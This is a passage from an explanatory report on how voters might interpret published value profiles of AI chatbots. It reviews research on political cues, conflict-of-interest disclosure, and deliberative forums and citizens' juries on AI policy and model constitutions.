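Voters may not have to read a value profile if someone they have good reason to trust reads it and tells them what to make of it. Political scientists call simple signals of this kind, such as endorsements and ratings, "cues." Cues are the main answer to the concern raised by low comprehension scores in the studies of labels and fairness rules. For example, few people can judge an insurance bill on its details, but many know whether insurance companies support it.

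### Five ballot measures on insurance

The best-known evidence comes from California in 1988, when the ballot had 29 propositions, including five rival plans for insurance. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Times Poll* that trial lawyers sponsored one of the five, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader another and the insurance industry two. The industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, partly through groups that looked like consumer organisations.

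Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, analysed a survey of people who had just voted. It asked them which measures would do what, such as limit lawyers' fees, and where the insurance industry stood on each. Lupia used the votes of people who knew both as a benchmark. The table shows how far the votes of less informed people were from that benchmark, in percentage points:

| Measure and sponsor | Knew few facts, but knew the insurers' position | Knew few facts and not the insurers' position |
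|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial lawyers) | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 (a legislator and an insurance executive) | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 (Nader) | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 (insurance industry) | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106 (insurance industry) | 2.0 | 34.8 |

People who knew little except what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. Knowing the insurers' position even seems to have mattered more than knowing the facts, since people who knew the facts but not the insurers' position differed from well-informed voters by 6 to 26 points.

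The match looks closer than it is because Lupia's scale gave people credit for wrong options they had left blank. Someone who answered at random would have counted as well informed about half the time. If correct choices score plus one, wrong ones minus one and blanks zero, the gaps for people who knew only the cue grow to between 3 and 8 points. The gaps for people who knew neither are still much larger, at 11 to 36 points.

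But people can vote like well-informed voters without voting for what they want. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins directly measured whether votes matched preferences. In 2008 they had students interview 1,002 voters outside polling stations in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Electricity companies had funded a campaign of almost $30 million against it. The students asked voters whether they wanted much more renewable energy even if their bills rose. Later, the students asked them how they had voted, tested them on two facts about the measure, and asked which side the companies were on.

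About 26 per cent voted against their own stated preference. As Lupia would have predicted, people who knew the companies' position did about as well as people who knew the facts. But neither group did detectably better than people who knew nothing. Two groups can therefore vote alike even if neither benefited from what it knew.

This result is weaker evidence against cues than it seems. Only 2.4 per cent of voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Some people may have used a cue and then forgotten it, and someone who favours renewable energy could have had good reasons to oppose this law.

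Mismatches were also more common among people who wanted more renewable energy. Of these, 35.7 per cent voted no, while 12.5 per cent of those who didn't want more voted yes. Burnett and colleagues see this as a sign that people vote no when a measure is complicated. If they are right, a proposal to adopt a public chatbot could lose votes because the chatbot's value profile is confusing, whatever values it describes.

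### Whom to believe

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins worked out when following a cue makes sense. In their model, which Lupia (2004) sets out in *The Democratic Dilemma*, a voter chooses between two options. A speaker, who may be lying, recommends one of them. The voter will follow this advice only if they think the speaker probably shares their interests and may know something they don't. To choose well, they must also be right about the speaker.

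Suppose a measure is equally likely to be good or bad for the voter, and the speaker knows which. In the model, speakers who share the voter's interests tell the truth and speakers with opposed interests lie. If the chance of shared interests is 80 per cent, the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent it is no better than guessing. Below that, the voter can't gain by doing the opposite of what the speaker recommends, because a speaker who expected this would change the recommendation.

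Outside forces can make up for a lack of shared interests. One is a penalty for lying, and another is verification, in which someone may replace a false statement with the truth before the voter acts on it. If *c* is the chance of shared interests and *v* is the chance of verification, the chance that the voter hears the truth is:

v + (1 − v) × c

Without verification, a voter has good reason to ignore a speaker who has only a 30 per cent chance of sharing the voter's interests. If the chance of verification, *v*, is 60 per cent, the voter hears the truth 72 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3).

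The model also covers speakers who have to pay to be heard, which helps explain how Californians could learn from insurers they distrusted. Anyone can claim to support a measure, but spending $65 million is a strong sign of what an industry wants. People who knew the insurers' position tended to vote the opposite way.

Lupia and McCubbins tested their theory in the laboratory and in a survey. In the laboratory, people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. They got advice from someone who might know the result and might be paid when they guessed wrong. In the survey, 1,464 Americans said whether spending money on prisons was a good idea. Some first heard that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. The host's influence depended mainly on whether people thought he understood the subject and usually agreed with them. Sharing his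 ideology mattered because it led people to expect to agree with him.

A political party would meet the first condition for many of its supporters, who know roughly how far it shares their views. But the party may know very little about a particular AI model. It may also defend a chatbot because its own ministers signed the contract, and its endorsement would then be a poor guide to how the chatbot answers questions.

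A consumer group could test the model itself. Nearly all voters want correct answers about benefits, as the group does, but they may disagree with its views on religion or taxation. On those subjects, they need to know which values the group applied before they follow its verdict. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could also advise voters, and it would have no product to sell.

The AI company knows the most about its model, but it also has the clearest reason to mislead, since it wants the sale. Voters should believe its profile only as far as penalties and checks support it. American contract rules now provide some penalties and checks, but the test results go to officials rather than voters. A company's admissions need less support than its boasts, because it probably has less reason to invent a finding that its model leans left, for example, than a finding of perfect balance.

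### When cues mislead

Voters don't always pick the right cue or interpret it correctly. In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) ran a mock presidential election and tracked the information people used. They studied five common cues: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll results and appearance. They counted a vote as correct if the person would have made the same choice with full information.

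Almost everyone used cues at times, especially when the choice was complex. Cues generally made political experts more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely to. This is a serious problem for the idea that cues can replace comprehension, because novices most need a replacement.

Lau and Redlawsk explain that an endorsement can mislead voters, who may misunderstand which candidate a group has endorsed or assume the wrong reason for the endorsement. For example, a consumer group might recommend a chatbot because it protects users' data. A voter who infers that the chatbot's answers about abortion must be balanced is mistaken, even though the group is honest and its endorsement is genuine. Groups could prevent some of these errors by giving the reason with the verdict, as in "We recommend this chatbot for privacy. We have not tested its politics."

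These findings are compatible with Lupia's, because his successful voters had correctly identified the insurers' position, whereas Lau and Redlawsk looked at whether people used cues at all, including cues that suited the choice badly. Insurance was also an easy case. Most people can guess what an insurance company wants from an insurance law, but it is much harder to guess what a software company's support for a model implies about the model's answers on religion. Cues can also be deliberately one-sided, like the messages that told each party's supporters that ChatGPT was biased against them.

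Even an accurate rating may have little effect on what people do. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, added ratings of news sources to people's social media feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. They also ruled out even small effects on whether people believed popular misinformation about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

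The heaviest consumers of misinformation may have moved to better sources, but the evidence is only suggestive. Such an effect can be missed in an average if most people rarely visit bad sources and so have little to change. A slant rating for chatbots might similarly matter most to the few people who use a heavily slanted one.

People choose news many times a day, often from habit, and may have no opinion of the organisation that rates it, whereas Californians voted on insurance once and already had opinions about insurers. The people who chose between two fact-checking chatbots in He and colleagues' study also had familiar names to guide them. A rating from an unknown laboratory would probably have less effect, at least until voters had learned whose side the laboratory tended to take.

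### Experts who disclose their values or interests

Research on scientists gives only weak support for the idea that a developer would lose the public's trust by admitting to any values at all. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments on how people view scientists who acknowledge their values. They examined whether it mattered if people shared the scientist's values, if the scientist's conclusion went against those values, and if the scientist was recommending a policy rather than assessing evidence.

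Their results suggested that acknowledging values could reduce trust, depending partly on whether people shared the values. Hicks and Lobato then repeated the experiment in *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022). Comparing the two sets of results, they found no evidence that disclosing values made people trust scientists less (a "transparency penalty") or more. The scientist's conclusion did seem to affect trust. A chatbot's users might likewise care more about its answer on rent control than about its maker's statement of values, although people may judge a company with something to sell more harshly than a scientist.

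Disclosing a financial interest can do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discounted an adviser's recommendations too little even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because some advisers seemed to feel that they had done their moral duty by disclosing the conflict and were now free to exaggerate. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they expected the listener to discount what they said.

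The same researchers studied these two mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In one experiment, people estimated house prices with the help of advisers who gained from high estimates. Advisers whose conflict had become known gave much more inflated figures, and the estimators did not discount them enough. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. Without disclosure, the adviser says $320,000 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $350,000 and the client prudently subtracts $20,000. The client has been more careful but ends up $30,000 too high instead of $20,000. (These figures are invented.)

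Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic because they make it far too obvious that the adviser is lying. That criticism may also apply to some chatbot research. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, which halved persuasion, told people that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds and hide this aim. A value profile usually describes a leaning that nobody instructed the system to have, so it will probably prompt less caution than that card did.

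Feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit the harm outside the laboratory, and so may competition. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers with reputations to protect tell clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Chatbot makers compete for private users, but a person claiming benefits has to use whichever chatbot the agency bought.

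Publishing a profile might make the people who decide whether to correct a chatbot's slant feel entitled to leave it uncorrected, though it won't make the chatbot itself feel entitled to exaggerate. The American order against "woke AI" gives these people some encouragement because it permits some slants if developers disclose them.

### The dispute over compulsory disclosure

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether governments should rely on disclosure at all. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider blame the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that have to comply and, above all, the limited ability of ordinary people to use what they receive. On this view, a clearer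 chart of GPT-4o's values would not solve the problem, because most people would still lack the time and background to act on it.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) offer a more useful answer in *Full Disclosure* because they concede much of the criticism. They examined 18 policies, including school report cards and nutritional labels, and found that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. But they blame faults that better design can sometimes fix, such as information that is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

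In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006), the same group and Elena Fagotto argue that information has to become part of the everyday decisions of both readers and the organisations that disclose it. Readers must come across it when they are making a choice, and the organisations must respond to what readers do. The standard example is a restaurant hygiene grade. A diner sees an A, B or C at the entrance, while it is still easy to go elsewhere, and the owner cleans the kitchen to avoid losing customers. According to *Fudging the Nudge*, Fung, Graham and Weil rated these grades one of only two "highly effective" systems.

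*Fudging the Nudge* disputes this success. It warns that New York's grades may give diners a false sense of certainty, and suggests showing the probability that a restaurant would get an A if it were inspected on another day. Value ratings should include a similar probability, since a model's answers vary too. For example, an entry could show that a model rated "balanced on tax" would probably receive the same rating in 70 out of 100 repeat tests.

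If even restaurant grades are doubtful, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about most long documents on company websites. Fung, Graham and Weil are more persuasive about what to try instead. For private users, the profile should appear in the menu where they choose a chatbot. For a ballot measure, Burnett and colleagues suggest adding a summary of about 250 words to the ballot itself, which would work like a nutrition label. It would remind people, just before they vote, of what they already know.

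But someone would have to write that summary, and campaigns fight hard over such wording. In 2008, supporters of a ban on same-sex marriage in California went to court because the official ballot title said the measure "eliminates" a right, but the court let the title stand. An official sentence about whether a public chatbot "leans left" would probably cause similar disputes.

### How a profile could work with few readers

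Disclosure may also change what an organisation does before the public reads anything. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) draws on interviews with professionals at mutual funds, which pool the savings of 128 million Americans. It argues that most of the protection investors get from disclosure doesn't depend on whether they read it. To write an accurate document and keep it up to date, a fund has to involve its lawyers and check its own practices, which affects how it designs and manages its investments. The interviewees have an interest in describing this work favourably, so the interviews are better evidence of how the process operates than of how much it protects investors.

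An AI company that had to publish a value profile would similarly have to decide what its model should do, test it and get someone to approve the results. An employee who found that the model gave worse help to religious users could point out that the company was about to publish a profile that said the opposite. This would work only if the company faced some penalty for publishing a false profile. Otherwise it could publish flattering survey answers without changing the model's behaviour.

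Journalists, campaign groups and rival companies could impose part of that penalty. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, a review of *Full Disclosure*, notes that the expectation of bad publicity is sometimes enough to make companies and government agencies fix a problem. A journalist could rerun a published test and report that the results didn't match. Voters would then need to understand only the headline, and a fairly small number of expert readers could serve a whole electorate.

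Suppose 20 experts read a profile, and each has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a particular false entry. The chance that at least one of them spots it is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, this would be the value of *v* if the correction always reached voters before they chose. Voters would then learn the truth roughly 92 per cent of the time, even from a company with a 30 per cent chance of sharing their interests. The calculation assumes that the experts work independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed test, they would be little better than one expert.

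Hickok has already done this kind of reading for others with Grok's model card, but the American government kept expanding its use of Grok after Hickok's coalition complained. Publicity puts pressure on a developer only if it makes the developer lose customers or an official lose votes.

Professional buyers have more direct power, because they can refuse to sign a contract. Disclosure should fit people's routines, and it comes closest to doing so for these buyers, who already read suppliers' documents as part of their job. An agency could require a profile with every bid, repeat some of the tests and write the results into the contract. Developers would then have a strong reason to comply even if no voter ever saw the profile. Nobody appears to have studied whether value profiles have this effect on AI developers, through either buyers or journalists.

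Pressure from buyers is easy to defend when it makes profiles more accurate, but more troubling when it changes the models' values. A government that buys models for dozens of agencies could use the profiles to reward developers whose models match its politics, and voters who relied on its officials to read them would be unlikely to find out.

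## What citizens learn when they deliberate about AI

Voters who don't trust AI companies or officials to interpret a value profile might trust a mini-public, a small group of ordinary citizens given time to study it. No mini-public appears to have studied a value profile, but several have discussed AI, and some of their organisers measured how much participants learned and how much their opinions changed.

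### How the two main formats work

In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, organisers first survey a large sample of the public. They invite some of these people to an event, usually over a weekend, and send them a briefing that sets out each proposal with arguments for and against. An advisory committee checks the briefing for balance. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The experts answer in front of everyone, and the groups move on to the next topic. Finally, participants answer the survey again in private. They don't have to agree on anything, so the main result is the difference between the two surveys.

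A citizens' jury is smaller and usually lasts longer. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, devised the format in the 1970s. A dozen or two jurors spend several days questioning witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and then vote or write a joint report.

In both formats, organisers rely on the written material and the experts to supply facts. Discussion should help people notice that they have misread something or overlooked an argument. The final survey or vote shows what people now think, but measures what they have learned only if it includes factual questions.

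### Reading or talking?

Discussion is the expensive part of these events, so it matters whether people could learn as much by reading the briefing at home. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, tested this during a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland. One hundred people spent a weekend discussing political reform and taxes at tables of eight. A second group received the same information but never met, and a third only answered the surveys. The people who met changed their opinions much more than those who only received the information, who hardly changed theirs. However, the people who came had volunteered and were unusually interested in politics, and it isn't certain that the people at home read the information.

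O'Malley and colleagues describe two earlier studies that suggest the opposite. In a citizens' jury of 12 people, the information phase mattered more than the discussion. In a Danish deliberative poll about joining the euro, opinions moved more during the weeks when people received the briefing than during the discussion weekend. But expecting to discuss the euro with strangers may have led people to read more carefully and talk about it at home, so the upcoming weekend may have caused some of the earlier change.

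*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that separated the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. Half the participants, chosen at random, discussed how local towns should share revenue and then whether to expand the airport. The other half discussed the issues in reverse order. Halfway through, everyone had received the briefing on both issues but had discussed only one. Discussion shifted opinions considerably on revenue sharing and only slightly on the airport. The airport had been in the news, and J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, points out that people had already thought and talked about it far more. Few voters have ever discussed whether a chatbot should rank freedom above security, so discussing AI values could also shift their opinions considerably.

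People can change their minds without learning anything. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in small groups at a national event. Well-justified arguments that one participant made directly to another consistently predicted opinion change, which Westwood attributes to persuasion rather than increased knowledge. A persuasive participant may still be wrong about what a profile of an AI system's values means. Lindell notes in *Internal dynamics at work* that deliberation can be good without changing anyone's opinion, as long as people gain knowledge and confront other perspectives. Organisers therefore have to test participants' knowledge to find out whether they have learned anything.

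### What a knowledge score means

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) did test it. In November 2025 the lab and Meta, the company that owns Facebook, held an online forum for 319 Americans on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions before and after the forum:

| Topic of the question | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
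|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2 | 78.7 |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| What it means for an LLM to "hallucinate" | 38.4 | 55.0 |
| How AI models learn | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| What kind of data LLMs use | 12.0 | 13.4 |

The average rose from 37.5 to 50.9 per cent, a gain of 13.4 percentage points. On a test of five questions, that is:

5 × 0.134 ≈ 0.67

After a briefing, small-group discussions and sessions with experts, a typical participant therefore went from about 1.9 correct answers to 2.5. That is as if two in every three participants had learned one more answer.

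Even this may overstate what the forum taught them. The lab also surveyed a control group before and after, but its report gives no knowledge scores for that group. People may do better on a second test because the first one made them curious, or because they saw something about AI in the news. If the control group had improved by 3 points, for example, the forum's effect would be 10.4 points rather than 13.4.

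The gains were also mostly in vocabulary. The lab itself concludes that the forum clarified definitions but didn't necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. Of the five questions, the one about data is the most relevant to a value profile, because training data is one source of a model's slant. Participants learned almost nothing about it, though the question may have been unusually hard, perhaps because it had more than one correct answer.

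An earlier forum on chatbots produced similar results. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 people who met online in October 2023, in separate events for Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The average score on five factual questions rose by 11.4 points in Germany, 9.5 in Spain and the United States, and 3.7 in Brazil. American participants answered only half the questions correctly afterwards, although the briefing contained all the answers.

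Participants seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge rather than corrected false beliefs. On questions with a single correct answer, knowledge tended to rise as fewer people chose "don't know". The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Knowing this would be useful background for reading a profile, but neither forum tested whether people could tell which way a particular model is biased.

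### How opinions changed

A Norwegian study does report knowledge for a control group, though participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, held a deliberative poll on three government uses of AI. Officials could use it to help decide where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

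| Use of AI | 118 participants, before and after | 89 people in the control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 in the control group. Arnesen and colleagues see this as evidence that people become more supportive of AI as they learn about specific uses. The comparison with the control group makes it fairly clear that the event raised support, but it doesn't show that knowledge was the reason. Participants also listened to experts and to one another, and might have been persuaded without understanding much more. In the surveys on fairness rules, people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. Learning could plausibly raise or lower support,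 depending on whether people discover benefits or drawbacks.

In the 2023 chatbot forum, most opinions changed little relative to the control group. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant effect: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. One of the clearest effects was on support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. On a scale from 0 to 10, this support fell by 1.1 points more among participants than in the control group in Brazil, and by 0.6 points more in the United States.

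Older deliberative polls seem to have changed far more opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites Fishkin's finding of significant change on 72 per cent of 58 measures in nine national polls. But O'Malley and colleagues complain that polls Fishkin reported in 2009 had no control groups. Opinions can change without a forum. In 2023, the American control group's support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, provided that users know, rose by 0.4 points. Without a control group, organisers could have credited this shift to the discussion.

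Two more forums took place in late 2025. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in one on AI agents, with 503 people in the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their social norms to ones that guess. The other forum was closer to a voter's choice because it dealt with an actual state law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's rules for software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care.

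### Two British juries

Citizens' juries give people more time to weigh a difficult choice. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two five-day juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, with 18 people each. The jurors chose between three imaginary AI systems:

- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its decisions.
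- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and could partly explain them.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

The jurors voted separately on four uses:

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

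The jurors argued that a transplant patient mainly needs a suitable kidney, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also thought explanations would help people spot bias, which worried them more in criminal justice than in stroke care. Voters would need to make similar distinctions between public services when they read a value profile.

Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for kidney patients to get an explanation, but only three chose a less accurate system that provided one. Asking only about importance, without making jurors choose, would have greatly exaggerated the demand for explanations.

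Van der Veer and colleagues report no test of knowledge, so the evidence of understanding comes from the jurors' arguments. The two juries also voted differently on job applicants, even though they had the same materials, presentations and facilitators. The Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, the compromise. A government that had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear public preference for System B. With so few jurors, the difference may come from who happened to be on each jury or from one or two persuasive speakers.

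The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped to fund the juries and drew on their findings when it wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions.

### Asking the public to shape a model's values

In most of these forums, people discussed how companies or governments should use AI. A few projects have asked the public what values a model should have, which is closer to the subject of a value profile. These projects gave participants very different tasks.

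Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Participants, all Americans, voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast about 34 votes each, on average. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. In tests, that model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, but the two had similar political leanings.

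In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people in several countries rank sample replies to contested questions and explain their choices. The company then compared these rankings with the ones its Model Spec implied. It found broad agreement and changed parts of the document where the two differed.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a harder task. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months, then choose three complete constitutions. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. To win federal contracts covered by the scheme, a company would have to train its model on one of the three chosen. Members would serve for two years, and later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

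| Exercise | What people do | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Vote on short rules and propose new ones | What a rule would require when it conflicts with another |
| OpenAI's comparison | Rank sample answers | What each answer gets wrong or leaves out |
| Frazier's council | Choose between whole constitutions | How a long document would affect a model's behaviour |

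Short rules are easy to read, but people can agree on them while disagreeing about how to apply them. Nelson observes in *What Do We Want From AI?* that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but people disagree sharply about what is fair in practice. Most voters would probably support both "Give balanced information" and "Don't repeat false claims", but they may disagree about what an AI should do when one side of a debate relies on a false claim. A separate vote on each rule would not reveal that disagreement.

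Sample answers make such conflicts concrete, and people can judge them without technical knowledge, though they may still miss a factual error or an important omission. Someone also has to decide which general rule the rankings support, and in OpenAI's exercise the company did this. A participant might have preferred a cautious answer about immigration because they disliked the other answer's tone, not because they wanted the model to be cautious about politics in general.

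Council members would have to predict a model's behaviour from a document, which is difficult even for the engineers who train it. Under Frazier's plan, they would get some help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which would evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform. If its evaluation included a value profile of each model, members could compare that profile with the constitution. Members would also have three months to prepare, far longer than the weekend in which Stanford's participants gained an average of two-thirds of a correct answer. But experts in government and industry would write the members' training materials, and both groups have an interest in which constitutions win.

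A council of 100 is also small for a close decision. If the public were evenly divided between two constitutions, a random council would still split 55 to 45 or wider about 37 per cent of the time. Frazier's plan reduces this problem by having the council choose three constitutions rather than one, so a narrow loser could still make the list.

### Who turns up and who talks

Critics object that the people who attend these events are not typical, even if organisers start with a random sample. For the 2023 chatbot forum in the United States, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of a panel that people choose to join. About a third were interested, and 41 per cent of those invited came. At that rate, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in about 13 or 14 per cent of the original sample. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207.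 Most of the British jurors answered an advertisement on a job website, and they received £500 for taking part.

Organisers reply that participants resemble the population. The British juries closely matched it on age and sex, and the organisers also chose jurors with a typical mix of prior views on automated decisions. Chang and colleagues point out that in most countries, participants and the control group held similar opinions before the event. But people in the control group had also expressed interest in taking part, so the comparison can't show whether volunteers differ from everyone else, though it is useful for measuring the forum's effect.

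Education is the most visible imbalance. In Norway, 61 per cent of the people recruited had higher education, against 36 per cent of those who didn't take part. The researchers adjusted the results for age, sex and county, which changed almost nothing, but they didn't adjust for education. Suppose 70 per cent of graduates and 50 per cent of other people would approve of a chatbot after discussing it. Approval would be 62 per cent in a group that was 61 per cent graduates, but 57 per cent in one that matched the population.

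Educated people might also dominate the discussion. Stanford's online platform tries to prevent this by managing the speaking queue and prompting people who have said little. More than 90 per cent of participants in the wearables forum agreed that it gave everyone an opportunity to take part. Average opinions differed significantly between education levels on only one proposal before the forum but on seven afterwards, whereas they should have become more similar if graduates had won everyone over. This is evidence against domination, but it is weak because only about 14 participants had not finished high school. The lab could provide better evidence by reporting knowledge scores for each level of education, which would show whether less educated participants learned as much as the rest.

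### Who sets the question

Even a representative group's answer depends on the question it is asked. The British jurors had to decide whether AI should explain itself "even if that results in less accurate decisions", but Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple, explainable system is sometimes just as accurate as a complex one. The organisers chose the accuracy figures to create clear choices, not to match real systems. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than job applicants or defendants, who might have spoken differently about explanations.

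An independent panel of three people reviewed the materials for bias, one group of researchers ran the juries and another analysed the discussions, and the team published its materials. These steps make it easier for outsiders to find a slant, as the researchers themselves did with the witnesses. Participants' impressions are another check. In the wearables forum, 20 per cent agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

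A mini-public on value profiles would face a more political version of the same problem, because someone would have to choose which issues to include and what to treat as the centre. Organisers could ask advisers from rival parties to approve the briefing. They could also give two randomly chosen groups different but equally defensible briefings. If the groups reached different conclusions, the public would know how much the framing had affected them.

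### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes a group more extreme. If most members lean one way at the start, they will hear more arguments for that side, and some will adopt a stronger version of it to win the others' approval. Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls are designed to prevent this. Organisers assign people to groups at random, the briefing and experts cover both sides, and participants record their final views privately and don't have to agree on a verdict.

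Random mixing doesn't produce balanced groups when most of the public already agrees. Before the wearables forum, 72.5 per cent of participants supported a proposal that users alone should control when AI glasses record, so a typical group of ten would have started with about seven supporters. After the forum, support was 85.5 per cent.

The published results cover 27 proposals on what the glasses may record and who should decide how people use them. Average opinion changed significantly on 12 of these. It moved further in the direction it already leaned on ten, and towards the middle on two. Sunstein's argument predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because the arguments for the majority's view were better. In Norway, average opinion on using AI for parole decisions moved from mild opposition to mild support, so groups do not always reinforce the view they start with.

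Averages also can't show what happened within each group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) separates three kinds of change in deliberative polls: whether people moved relative to one another, whether opinions became more or less spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them. The last measure needs a control group, because someone whose usual view is 8 out of 10 may happen to answer 10 in the first survey and will probably give a lower answer in the second even without discussion.

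Organisers could test Sunstein's explanation because some small groups will by chance start out more favourable to a proposal than others. If group pressure is changing people's views, the groups that start out most favourable should move furthest in favour. If people are mainly responding to the same briefing and experts, groups with different starting points should end up closer together.

### When a company pays

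Companies have obvious reasons to sponsor forums about their own products. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum and helped Stanford design it. Broxmeyer, a Meta director, says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

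Some results are convenient for Meta, which could reasonably regard its forums as good marketing. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national groups that took part between 2023 and 2025, by 1 to 12 percentage points. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent.

Something other than sponsorship could explain the rise in support for AI, since support also rose in Norway, where university researchers ran the poll. Participants in the sponsored discussions also rejected ideas that a maker of AI glasses might like. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Stanford ran these discussions, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers included civil society groups such as the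 Center for Democracy and Technology.

These safeguards protect the answers more convincingly than the agenda. The 27 proposals on AI glasses covered when they should record and who should set the rules, but none addressed whether companies should sell them at all. A company can also publish a forum's results and then ignore them. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which public consultation becomes a token exercise, and proposes making his council's choices a condition of federal contracts. Without such a law, a company could answer this criticism by announcing before a forum which decisions the results would affect, and listing afterwards what it had changed and what it had refused to change.

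## Passing a small group's findings, or a chatbot's explanation, to all voters

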